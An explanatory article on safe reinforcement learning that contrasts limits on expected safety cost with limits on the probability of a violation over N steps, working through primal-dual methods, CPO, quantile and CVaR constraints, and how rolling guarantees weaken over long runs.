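# Limiting the probability of a safety violation over the next N steps in reinforcement learning, compared with limiting expected cost

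## How is an agent trained under a safety constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on how dangerous the learned behaviour may be. Most work in the field limits the expected, or average, total of some safety cost, such as the time a robot spends where it should not be. The alternative is to require that the agent avoid every unsafe state throughout the next $N$ steps with probability at least $h$. The two limits are nearly equivalent for some problems, but in general they lead to different behaviour and call for different training methods.

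### The agent, its reward and its policy

The program that learns is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of the environment (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state, which usually depends partly on chance. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. If the transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, the set-up is a *Markov decision process*.

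A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the rule involves chance, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy, now usually by changing the weights of a neural network, so that the agent collects more reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as a typical use because it has a clear goal (take the king) but no obvious way to reach it. The agent normally does not know the transition probabilities, so it learns what an action leads to by taking it. This is harmless in chess but a serious problem on a factory floor.

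An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about nine tenths at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) treats $\gamma$ as a measure of how short-sighted the agent is. It also links $\gamma$ to episode length, because discounting amounts to adding up undiscounted rewards over an episode that has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending after each step. The expected return $J_r(\pi)$ is the average of $R$ over many episodes under policy $\pi$, and reinforcement learning ordinarily aims to maximize it.

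A policy that earns high reward can still be dangerous. Paternain and colleagues describe a self-driving car rewarded for arriving quickly, whose best policy may include driving very close to other cars. A large negative reward for dangerous states would make the agent mostly avoid them, but Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that the designer still would not know how large the risk is. The agent might fail once in a hundred episodes or once in a million, depending on how the penalty compares with the rest of the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki also doubt that a chemical plant's yield and an explosion that may kill people should be combined in a single number. With a constraint, the reward describes the task, and the designer sets the acceptable level of danger separately.

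### The two problem statements

The *safe set* contains the states the agent is allowed to be in. Every other state is unsafe, and a time step spent in an unsafe state is a *violation*. The simplest *safety cost* is 1 for each violation and 0 for every other step, so that the total cost of an episode is just a count. (A cost can measure other things too. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez mention an electric car whose energy use must not exceed what the battery holds.) With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost per episode and $d$ for the budget, the expected-cost problem is

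$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for episodes of fixed length. Many papers discount the cost the same way as the reward, and some have several costs, each with its own budget.

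The probability problem has the same objective and a different constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi\big(s_{t+1}, \dots, s_{t+N} \text{ all in the safe set}\big) \ge h .$$

Here $N$ is the *look-ahead horizon*, $h$ is the *threshold*, and $\delta = 1-h$ is the *risk allowance*, the highest acceptable probability of at least one violation. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, impose this condition from every safe state the agent reaches. They look only a finite number of steps ahead because no policy can maintain a given level of safety forever when the disturbances acting on a system have no upper bound. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, apply the threshold once, to the whole episode from its start. Control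 theorists usually call a condition of this kind a *joint chance constraint* because a single probability covers all the steps together.

Let $K$ be the number of violations in an episode, and suppose the look-ahead horizon covers the whole episode. The expected-cost constraint then limits the mean of $K$, so that $E[K] \le d$, while the probability constraint limits the chance of at least one violation, so that $P(K \ge 1) \le 1-h$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a suitable choice of cost can make the first constraint imply the second, but that the two are not equivalent.

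In a toy example, a delivery robot has episodes of 21 steps and picks one of two routes before the first step. The shortcut earns a reward of 10, but it carries a 10% chance of a slip, which leaves the robot in a hazard, outside the safe set, for 10 steps. The robot still earns the 10 if it slips. The detour earns 6 and never leads to a slip. There is no discounting, each step in the hazard has a cost of 1, and the look-ahead horizon covers the whole episode, so $N = 21$. The robot may randomise between the routes, so a policy is defined by the probability $p$ of taking the shortcut. The budget $d$ limits $p$ in one problem and the threshold $h$ limits it in the other, and budgets and thresholds that look equally strict allow very different values of $p$.

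### Putting a price on the constraint

A learning algorithm improves a policy by pushing a single score upwards. A constrained problem has two quantities in it, so something has to combine them, and the standard device is the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$. It acts as a price, in units of reward, on each unit of safety cost:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

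When $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximising $L$ over policies is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$ at every step. The cost adds up over time exactly as the reward does, so the two combine into one signal and no new learning algorithm is needed. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason expected-cost constraints are popular.

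The penalty coefficient is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred enormous safety costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. Any usable range lay between these values, and a designer could not have worked out where from the task alone. Paternain and colleagues describe the same failure when the coefficient is too high, with policies that are safe because they do not achieve the goal.

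So the usual practice is to let the algorithm find $\lambda$ while it trains the policy. This is the *primal-dual* method ("primal" for the policy, "dual" for the multiplier), and it is a loop:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its return and its safety cost.
2. Improve the policy a little on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. Update the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and start again.

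With a budget of 5, a measured cost of 8 and a step size of 0.1, the cost exceeds the budget by 3, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.3 and violations weigh more heavily in the next round of policy improvement. If the measured cost later drops to 3, $\lambda$ falls by 0.2 and the agent can take a little more risk again. When the loop settles, either the cost equals the budget or $\lambda$ has fallen to zero because the constraint was not restricting the agent. The final $\lambda$ is roughly the extra return the agent would gain from one more unit of budget, and Chen and colleagues read it as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy.

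In optimisation problems generally, the best value that any multiplier can achieve may differ from the true constrained optimum, and the difference is called the *duality gap*. Paternain and colleagues proved that for the expected-cost form this gap becomes arbitrarily small when the class of policies is rich enough. A finite neural network meets that condition only approximately, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient steps will reach the optimum. Still, it is a decent reason to trust the training loop, which remains in everyday use. *SGPC* (2026) lists SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and PPO-Lag as examples, each of which adds a learned multiplier to a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

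Chen and colleagues write the same kind of expression for the probability constraint, $J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,(P_\pi(\text{no violation}) - h)$. Step 3 of the loop still works, but step 2 does not, because the probability of a run without violations is not a sum of costs over single steps and so cannot be merged with the reward into one ordinary signal. For a long time nobody had an explicit formula for how this probability changes as the policy changes, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why researchers settled on cumulative costs. If they are right, researchers adopted that default at least as much for convenience as because of any view about what safety means.

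### How expected cost became the default

The probability version is older as a general idea. Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) introduced a method for planning over time under uncertainty and gave the field the term "chance constraint" for a constraint that must hold with some minimum probability. Control engineers adopted the idea. For example, Schwarm and Nikolaou's *Chance Constrained Model Predictive Control* applied chance constraints to the outputs of an industrial process, using a type of controller that replans a short stretch of the future at every step. The standard reference for the expected-cost version is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping the others under set limits. Linear programming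 solves such problems exactly when there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, but neither condition holds for a walking robot with a neural network policy.

Achiam and colleagues brought the expected-cost constraint to that setting with Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO. They objected that the primal-dual loop offers a guarantee only for the final policy and none for the policies used during training. CPO therefore treats every update as a constrained optimization problem. It uses data gathered with the current policy to estimate how a change in the network's weights would alter the return and the safety cost. It then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in return that keeps the predicted cost within $d$ and the new policy close to the old one. The limit on how far the policy can move defines a *trust region*, which is needed because the predictions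 are only accurate near the current policy. CPO also uses multipliers, but it computes them from scratch at each update instead of gradually adjusting a single multiplier. If a bad step has left the policy's cost so far above $d$ that no change within the trust region can bring it back, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

The accompanying theorem bounds how far a single update can overshoot the budget. The bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it is probably too loose to give much assurance, and the experiments are more important evidence. They covered two tasks, running in a circle and gathering apples among bombs, with simulated bodies ranging from a point mass to a simple humanoid. CPO held the cost close to the limit in all of them. The primal-dual baseline usually met the limit by the end of training, but its cost swung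 above and below the limit during training. In the circle task with the four-legged robot, the baseline showed no problem until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks prevented violations but substantially reduced the return.

In most of these experiments, Achiam and colleagues defined the cost as the count of violations plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which served as a safety margin. The best-known expected-cost method therefore already included the N-step risk in its cost, but did not limit that risk separately.

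Later papers continue to use and discuss CPO. Shen and colleagues prefer chance constraints, but they call expected-cost constraints the typical first choice in safe reinforcement learning and use CPO within their own method. *CSPO* (2026) still describes CPO among its related algorithms. CPO's safety during training is more disputed. Vignola and colleagues place it among methods that ensure safety only at convergence and may break the constraint while learning, a much harsher assessment than the original paper's. The assessments probably differ because the guarantee applies to an idealised update, while the practical algorithm uses linear approximations and finite samples. Mestres and colleagues criticise expected-cost methods in general on similar grounds. Their own algorithm accepts either kind of constraint, and they prove that, with high probability, any violation during training stays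 within a bound set by the bias and sampling error of its estimates.

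## Why limit the probability of a violation instead of the expected cost?

CPO and the primal-dual methods try to keep average cost within a budget. Researchers who prefer a probability constraint object that a policy can meet this budget exactly and still behave in a way its designer would never accept. Chen and colleagues point out that an expected-cost constraint allows violations in every episode, as long as there are not too many. They argue that even one collision is unacceptable for a self-driving car. They would like to require safety in every possible episode, but they consider that too ambitious, so they require it with high probability instead. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that, on average, the car does not crash. Mestres and colleagues, who train humanoid robots and drones, add that safety requirements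 in robotics often already take the form of probabilities, such as a limit on the chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the budget is one violation per episode, so $d = 1$, and every episode lasts at least 100 steps. Policy A commits exactly one violation in every episode. Policy B commits none in 99% of episodes and 100 in the remaining 1%. In terms of the violation count $K$,

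$$E_A[K] = 1 \times 1 = 1, \qquad E_B[K] = 0.01 \times 100 = 1 .$$

Both policies have an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, but the probability of at least one violation is 100% for policy A and 1% for policy B. If the look-ahead horizon covers the whole episode and the threshold is $h = 0.95$, policy B easily meets the probability constraint and policy A fails it by the largest possible margin.

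The primal-dual loop also fails to distinguish A from B, because its updates to $\lambda$ depend only on the gap between average cost and budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) observe in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that two policies with the same average cost produce the same gap, however differently their costs are spread across episodes. The gap is zero for both A and B, so $\lambda$ does not change and the agent drifts towards whichever policy earns more reward.

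Which policy is safer depends on what counts as a violation. If a violation means hitting a pedestrian, policy A is unacceptable. If it means spending one time step slightly above a motor's rated temperature, A is probably harmless, while B may burn out the motor once in a hundred runs.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use a very small decision process to show the spread of costs. The agent starts in a state with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent in the same state. Going right ends the episode. In one version, the total damage in an episode must be at most 5 with probability one. The best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. The other version only limits expected damage to at most $c$. For this version, Castellano and colleagues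 use a policy that goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step, which makes the expected damage exactly $c$.

Their histograms show that damage varies greatly between episodes. With $c = 5$, the agent goes left with probability 5/6, which implies that one episode in six ends with no damage, about a third end with more than 5 units, and 2.6% end with 20 or more.

The example makes the expected-cost constraint look a little worse than it is, because going left exactly five times also has an expected damage of 5 and earns the same expected reward, so it is optimal under both constraints. When the constraint limits an expected total, policies without memory can do as well as any others, so algorithms search only among those and find the erratic policy. Under the probability-one limit, the agent has to keep track of the damage so far, because the only policy without memory that satisfies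 the limit goes right immediately and earns nothing. The example shows only that an expected-cost constraint provides no reason to prefer the steady policy to the erratic one.

Tetteh and Fleming evaluated policies trained with five standard expected-cost algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. This average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget across algorithms and tasks. However, in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average over all episodes also exceeded the budget, so those policies violated the expected-cost constraint itself. Only CPO on one task kept its average cost within the limit, at 19, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139.

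In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jung, Cho and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach goals while avoiding hazards, using a primal-dual algorithm with an average cost limit of 15 per episode. The algorithm worked as intended, keeping the average close to 15 in all three versions of the task, but about 35% of episodes still exceeded 15. This is unsurprising, because when the average is at the limit, many episodes will exceed it unless costs barely vary.

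### What a probability leaves out

A probability constraint depends only on whether an episode contains a violation, not on how many it contains. If policy B's bad episodes contained one violation instead of 100, its expected cost would drop from 1 to 0.01, but its probability of a violation would still be 1%, so no threshold could accept the new policy and reject the old one. The constraint also gives the agent no reason to avoid more violations after the first. This matters little if the first violation wrecks the car, but a lot if the robot could have left the hazard and carried on.

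For this reason, Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but unsuitable when outcomes range from mild to terrible. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues likewise find them most useful when there is a well-defined failure state (*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, 2015).

Wear on a gearbox has no such state until very late. Each hour of rough driving does a little more harm, and a company that runs ten thousand trips pays a repair bill close to ten thousand times the average per trip, so the company cares about the expected cost. Majumdar and Pavone criticize expected cost but accept it where the distribution of costs has no long tail, meaning no small share of outcomes with extremely high costs. They also propose six axioms that any sensible measure of risk for robots should satisfy, and expected cost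 satisfies all of them. One axiom is that a robot whose costs are never higher than another's in any outcome must not count as the riskier of the two.

In the electric-car example from Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, energy consumption adds up over a drive, but the battery limits each drive separately. A car whose *average* consumption equals its battery capacity could easily run flat on half its trips. Similarly, one patient's low drug dose does not cancel out another patient's overdose. Both examples support adding up costs within an episode but give little reason to average the totals across episodes.

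Expected cost also has a practical advantage, because a cost that adds up merges easily with the reward and gives the agent feedback on each step. In one of policy B's bad episodes, a learning algorithm receives 100 cost signals that show which steps incurred a cost, whereas a yes-or-no outcome gives it one signal for the whole episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, call this kind of yes-or-no signal extremely sparse and find that estimates based on it become unstable as the permitted probability of a violation shrinks.

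But part of that difficulty comes from rare events, and using expected cost does not remove it. A batch of 100 episodes under policy B has a 37% chance of containing no bad episode, and then the measured cost and the measured probability are both zero. Since B's total cost is always either 0 or 100, estimates of its average cost and of its violation probability have the same relative error. Expected cost is much easier to measure for policies like A, but people don't worry about missing those policies.

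The two constraints are also formally closer than the dispute suggests, and the disagreement is about what to count. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, note that a probability is itself an expected value: the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. A probability constraint is therefore an expected-cost constraint in which each episode with a violation costs 1, no matter how many violations it contains.

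### Limiting the chance of an expensive episode

The electric car needs a limit on the probability that one drive uses too much energy. With $C$ for the total cost of an episode, that limit is

$$P_\pi(C > d) \le \delta .$$

Jung and colleagues call the left-hand side the *outage probability* and mention lost packets in telecommunications as another use. If each violation costs 1 and $d = 0$, the inequality becomes the probability constraint for a whole episode. A larger $d$ lets the agent commit a few violations without penalty.

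Raising $d$ from 0 to 1 reverses which policy is more likely to exceed the budget. At $d = 0$, A exceeds it in every episode and B in 1% of them. At $d = 1$, A never exceeds it, while B still does in 1% of episodes.

Jung and colleagues give the example of a car that can take either of two roads to its goal. The first road has a lower average cost but a long tail, so costs above 10 are fairly common. The second has a higher average cost that rarely goes above 10 on any one trip. If a cost above 10 is a catastrophe, the car should take the second road, yet a limit on expected cost favours the first.

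An equivalent way to write the limit uses a *quantile*. The $h$-quantile of the total cost is the smallest number that at least a fraction $h$ of episodes stay at or below:

$$q_h = \min\{x : P_\pi(C \le x) \ge h\} .$$

If at least 95% of episodes cost at most $d$, then at most 5% cost more, and vice versa. So requiring $q_h \le d$ is the same as requiring $P_\pi(C > d) \le 1-h$. In finance, this quantile is called *value at risk*. Jung and colleagues switched to the quantile constraint because they found it too hard to build a training objective directly from the outage probability. They trained their algorithm in the same three simulated tasks with targets of 10% and 20%, and it kept the share of over-budget episodes close to each target.

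Like the probability it replaces, the quantile doesn't reflect how large the worst costs are. Majumdar and Pavone compare two sets of costs. In the first, the cost is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In the second, the probabilities are the same but the costs are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. The 70% quantile is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it will choose the second, with its 20% chance of a cost of ten billion. Policy B has the same problem in a milder form. Its quantile is 0 for every threshold up to 99% and 100 for every threshold above that, so a designer who chose 99% would conclude that B has no cost.

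Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to deal with this by moving the limit further into the tail. Their constraint adds a safety margin to the average cost and requires the sum to stay within the budget. To set the margin, they take the episodes whose costs exceed the average and fit a curve to the excess, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare, very large values. They fit a curve because extreme episodes are too scarce to estimate a far quantile by counting. The constraint still limits only a single point of the cost distribution, and costs beyond that point remain unlimited.

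### Averaging the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\delta$ of episodes. Majumdar and Pavone describe it as a measure of "how bad is bad". Chow and colleagues define it by

$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\delta}\,E\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\},$$

here rewritten in terms of $\delta$. The number $\nu$ is a trial cutoff between ordinary and bad episodes. The formula adds to the cutoff the average amount by which costs exceed it, scaled up by $1/\delta$, and the cutoff that makes the result smallest turns out to be the quantile.

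For policy B with $\delta = 0.05$, the best cutoff is 0. The average excess is then $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, and dividing by 0.05 gives a CVaR of 20. Counting episodes gives the same result, because the worst 5 in 100 include one with cost 100 and four with cost 0, for an average of 20. Jung and colleagues instead define CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at least the quantile. This definition is correct for continuous costs but fails for counts. Policy B's 95% quantile is 0 and every episode has a cost of at least 0, so the definition gives the overall average of 1 instead of 20.

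| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one violation | 100% | 1% |
| Probability that total cost exceeds 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 95% quantile of total cost | 1 | 0 |
| 99.5% quantile of total cost | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

With a budget of 1, policy B meets a limit on the 95% quantile but badly fails a limit on CVaR at the same level. Any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the quantile limit, because the average of the worst 5% of costs is never below the cost at which the worst 5% begins. Changing $\delta$ adjusts CVaR between the expected cost, which it equals when $\delta = 1$, and the worst possible cost, which it approaches as $\delta$ goes to zero.

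Majumdar and Pavone prefer CVaR to the quantile partly because of how risks combine. If two independent robots each have a 4% chance of an episode that costs 100, and no cost otherwise, the 95% quantile is 0 for each robot. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one bad episode, so the 95% quantile for the pair is 100, and an inspector who approved each robot separately would have to reject the pair. CVaR at the 5% level is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace value at risk, which is a quantile, with CVaR for assessing market risk.

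Switching to CVaR accomplishes very little for collisions. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, proves that a CVaR limit on a yes-or-no cost is just a stricter probability constraint. If a collision costs 1 and has probability $p$, the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of $p/0.1$, as long as $p$ is below 10%. Limiting that average to 0.2 is the same as requiring $p \le 0.02$, which the designer could have specified directly. CVaR matters when bad episodes differ in how bad they are. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples such as the side effects of a medical treatment and the shortages that follow a rare surge in demand. Jung and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that an insurer setting a premium needs CVaR, while a company that has to guarantee an accident rate for its cars needs the quantile.

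Both measures are hard to estimate when $\delta$ is small, because the estimates depend on a handful of episodes. One workaround is to assume that total costs are normally distributed and compute CVaR from their mean and variance. Jung and colleagues tested a method of this kind. In theory, its CVaR limit should have been more than enough to keep the outage probability below the target, but the outage probability exceeded the target in two of the three tasks. They attribute this to the normal distribution being a poor approximation of the tail.

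Tangri and Calliess also use only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost, but they make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Their constraint, derived from a classical result called Cantelli's inequality, is

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}} \;\le\; d ,$$

and any policy that meets it also meets the CVaR and quantile limits. For policy A the left-hand side is 1, because its cost never varies. For policy B it is 100 at $\delta = 0.01$, the same as CVaR, and about 44 at $\delta = 0.05$, more than double the CVaR of 20. The price of the steadier estimate is that some policies with acceptable tails fail the test.

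A better measure of tail costs does not guarantee that an agent can reduce them. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stronger kinds of constraint, two of them based on CVaR, on a navigation task crowded with hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above roughly 130, more than five times the budget. On two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought this average cost within budget and kept a good return. They suggest that the results differed because the agent could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding only in the running tasks. The runners could stay under the speed limit and still cover ground, whereas safe episodes in the navigation task were either rare or earned almost no reward.

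## Does the threshold cover the whole episode, the next N steps or each step?

A threshold $h$ means little until the designer says which stretch of time it covers and from which moment to judge it. For example, a 95% chance of avoiding every crash would be good over a car's lifetime but terrible over a single trip. Researchers mostly choose between the four versions in the table, where $T$ is the length of an episode.

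| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Whole episode | $P_\pi(s_1,\dots,s_T \text{ all safe}) \ge h$, judged once, from the start |
| Rolling | $P_\pi(s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+N} \text{ all safe}) \ge h$, judged afresh from every safe state $s_t$ that the agent reaches |
| Per step | $P_\pi(s_t \text{ safe}) \ge h$ for each $t$ separately, judged from the start |
| Probability one | $P_\pi(s_1,\dots,s_T \text{ all safe}) = 1$ |

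Mestres and colleagues use the whole-episode version for their robots. Their framework also covers, as a separate case, the rolling N-step version that Shen and colleagues use. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues write the per-step version as a limit on the expected cost at each time step. If a violation costs 1 and a safe step costs 0, this is the same as limiting the probability of a violation at each step.

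### How the four versions differ

At the same $h$, the per-step constraint is weaker than the whole-episode one, and the gap can be large. Policy A, described earlier, commits one violation in every episode, while policy B commits 100 violations in 1% of episodes. If episodes last exactly 100 steps and A's violation is equally likely to fall on any step, each step is safe with probability 99% under both policies. No per-step threshold can therefore distinguish them, even though the probability that a whole episode is safe is 0% under A and 99% under B.

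Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a guarantee on the entire trajectory is generally more meaningful when the task has an end. They attribute the popularity of per-step constraints to controllers that run indefinitely, for which the probability of staying safe over the whole trajectory is usually zero.

A stricter per-step rule requires the next state to be safe with probability $h$, given the agent's current state. This is the rolling constraint with $N = 1$.

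The whole-episode and rolling versions differ in how they treat risks the agent has already decided to take. The delivery robot from the earlier example can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a slip or a detour with none. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it has a 95% chance of avoiding a violation, which meets a whole-episode threshold of 0.95. Suppose the slip can only happen some way along the shortcut. Once the robot has set off on the shortcut, its chance of avoiding a slip is 90%, so a rolling constraint with the same threshold and a long enough look-ahead rules out the shortcut altogether.

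*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) studies how the probability of finishing the mission safely changes as the mission proceeds. On average, it stays the same. The robot's probability is 95% before the coin toss and either 100% or 90% afterwards, which still average 95%. Unlike a rolling constraint, a whole-episode constraint allows the probability to vary with the outcome in this way.

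The theory of Shen and colleagues requires the threshold to hold at every safe state, but the version they train averages the probability of a violation over the possible starting states. They note that the threshold then no longer has to hold at each state. An agent could meet it on average while being very safe from nine starting states and fairly dangerous from the tenth.

These differences disappear when $h = 1$, because if each step is certain to be safe, so is the whole run, however long. Wachi and colleagues list several versions of this requirement, including one whose limit changes over time, as the speed limit does during a drive.

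### Computing safety N steps ahead

Let $S_N(s)$ be the probability that an agent in state $s$ is safe now and stays safe for the next $N$ steps under its policy. With no steps to go, only the current state matters:

$$S_0(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the safe set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For longer horizons, the agent has to be safe now, move to some next state $s'$, and then stay safe for $N-1$ more steps from there:

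$$S_N(s) = S_0(s)\; E\big[S_{N-1}(s')\big].$$

The factor $S_0(s)$ sets the result to zero once a path enters an unsafe state, so a path that leaves the safe set and comes back still counts as a failure.

For example, a robot walking along a raised platform can be in the middle, at the edge or on the ground, which is unsafe. From the middle, it stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to the middle with probability 0.8 and falls with probability 0.2. The probability of staying safe for one step is therefore 1 from the middle and 0.8 from the edge. Over two steps, the probability from the middle is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$. Each further row of the table comes from the row above it in the same way.

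| Steps ahead | Middle | Edge | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.784 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.944 | 0.770 | 0 |

A three-step episode that starts in the middle meets a whole-episode threshold of 0.95, but a four-step episode falls just short. The rolling constraint fails even at $N = 1$, because the robot sometimes reaches the edge, where its chance of surviving the next step is only 80%. In the long run, each additional step multiplies the probability of surviving the whole episode by about 0.98, so the probability is roughly 16% after 100 steps.

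The values above belong to one fixed policy. Schmid and colleagues use the same recursion to find the highest safety any policy could achieve, by taking the best action at each step instead of the one the policy would choose. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, build on this best-action version to find the states from which an agent can keep meeting a rolling constraint. Their procedure is short:

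1. Compute the best achievable $N$-step safety for every state in the safe set.
2. Remove the states where it is below $h$, and treat them as unsafe from now on.
3. Repeat with the smaller set until there is nothing left to remove.

The repetition is needed because removing a state makes its neighbours more dangerous. On the platform with $N = 3$ and $h = 0.95$ (and no choice of actions), the first round removes the edge. The robot now has to stay in the middle for three steps, which happens with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, so the second round removes the middle too, leaving no states. With $h = 0.75$, both states pass in the first round, so neither is removed.

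Gao, Johansson and Xie ran the procedure on a small unstable system with Gaussian noise. With $N = 5$ and $h = 0.8$ it stopped after eight rounds, and the surviving set never grew when they raised $N$ or $h$. In another example, a controller heats and cools a room that should stay between 23°C and 28°C. From any starting temperature in that range, the best policy keeps the room within it for 50 one-minute steps with probability above 0.98. From 1,000 simulated runs starting at 23°C, the coldest permitted start, they estimated a 1.5% probability of dropping below the range, within the 2% allowed.

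### How the guarantee shrinks over a long run

A rolling constraint applies to each window of $N$ steps, but a robot may run for thousands of steps. Suppose the constraint holds from every safe state the agent reaches. The agent gets through the first window with probability at least $h$. If it does, it is in a safe state, so it gets through the second window with probability at least $h$ too, and so on. Over $M$ consecutive windows,

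$$P_\pi(\text{no violation in } MN \text{ steps}) \ge h^M .$$

With a threshold of $h = 0.95$ and windows of $N = 20$ steps, a run of 1,000 steps contains 50 windows. If each window has a 95% chance of being safe given that the earlier ones were, the whole run has a $0.95^{50}$ chance of being safe, or about 7.7%. To guarantee 95% over the whole run, the threshold for each window has to be $0.95^{1/50}$, or about 0.999.

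| Look-ahead horizon | Windows in 1,000 steps | Guarantee over 1,000 steps if $h = 0.95$ | Threshold needed for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | practically zero | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 50 | 7.7% | 0.9990 |
| 100 | 10 | 60% | 0.9949 |
| 200 | 5 | 77% | 0.9898 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |

These are lower bounds, and a designer can't tell from the constraint alone how close an agent comes to them, because that depends on how its risk is spread over the episode. A robot with a 0.26% chance of an accident at every step has a 95% chance of surviving any 20 steps but only a 7.7% chance of surviving 1,000. A robot whose only danger is a 5% chance of a collision at a doorway near the start meets the same rolling constraint, and its chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is 95%.

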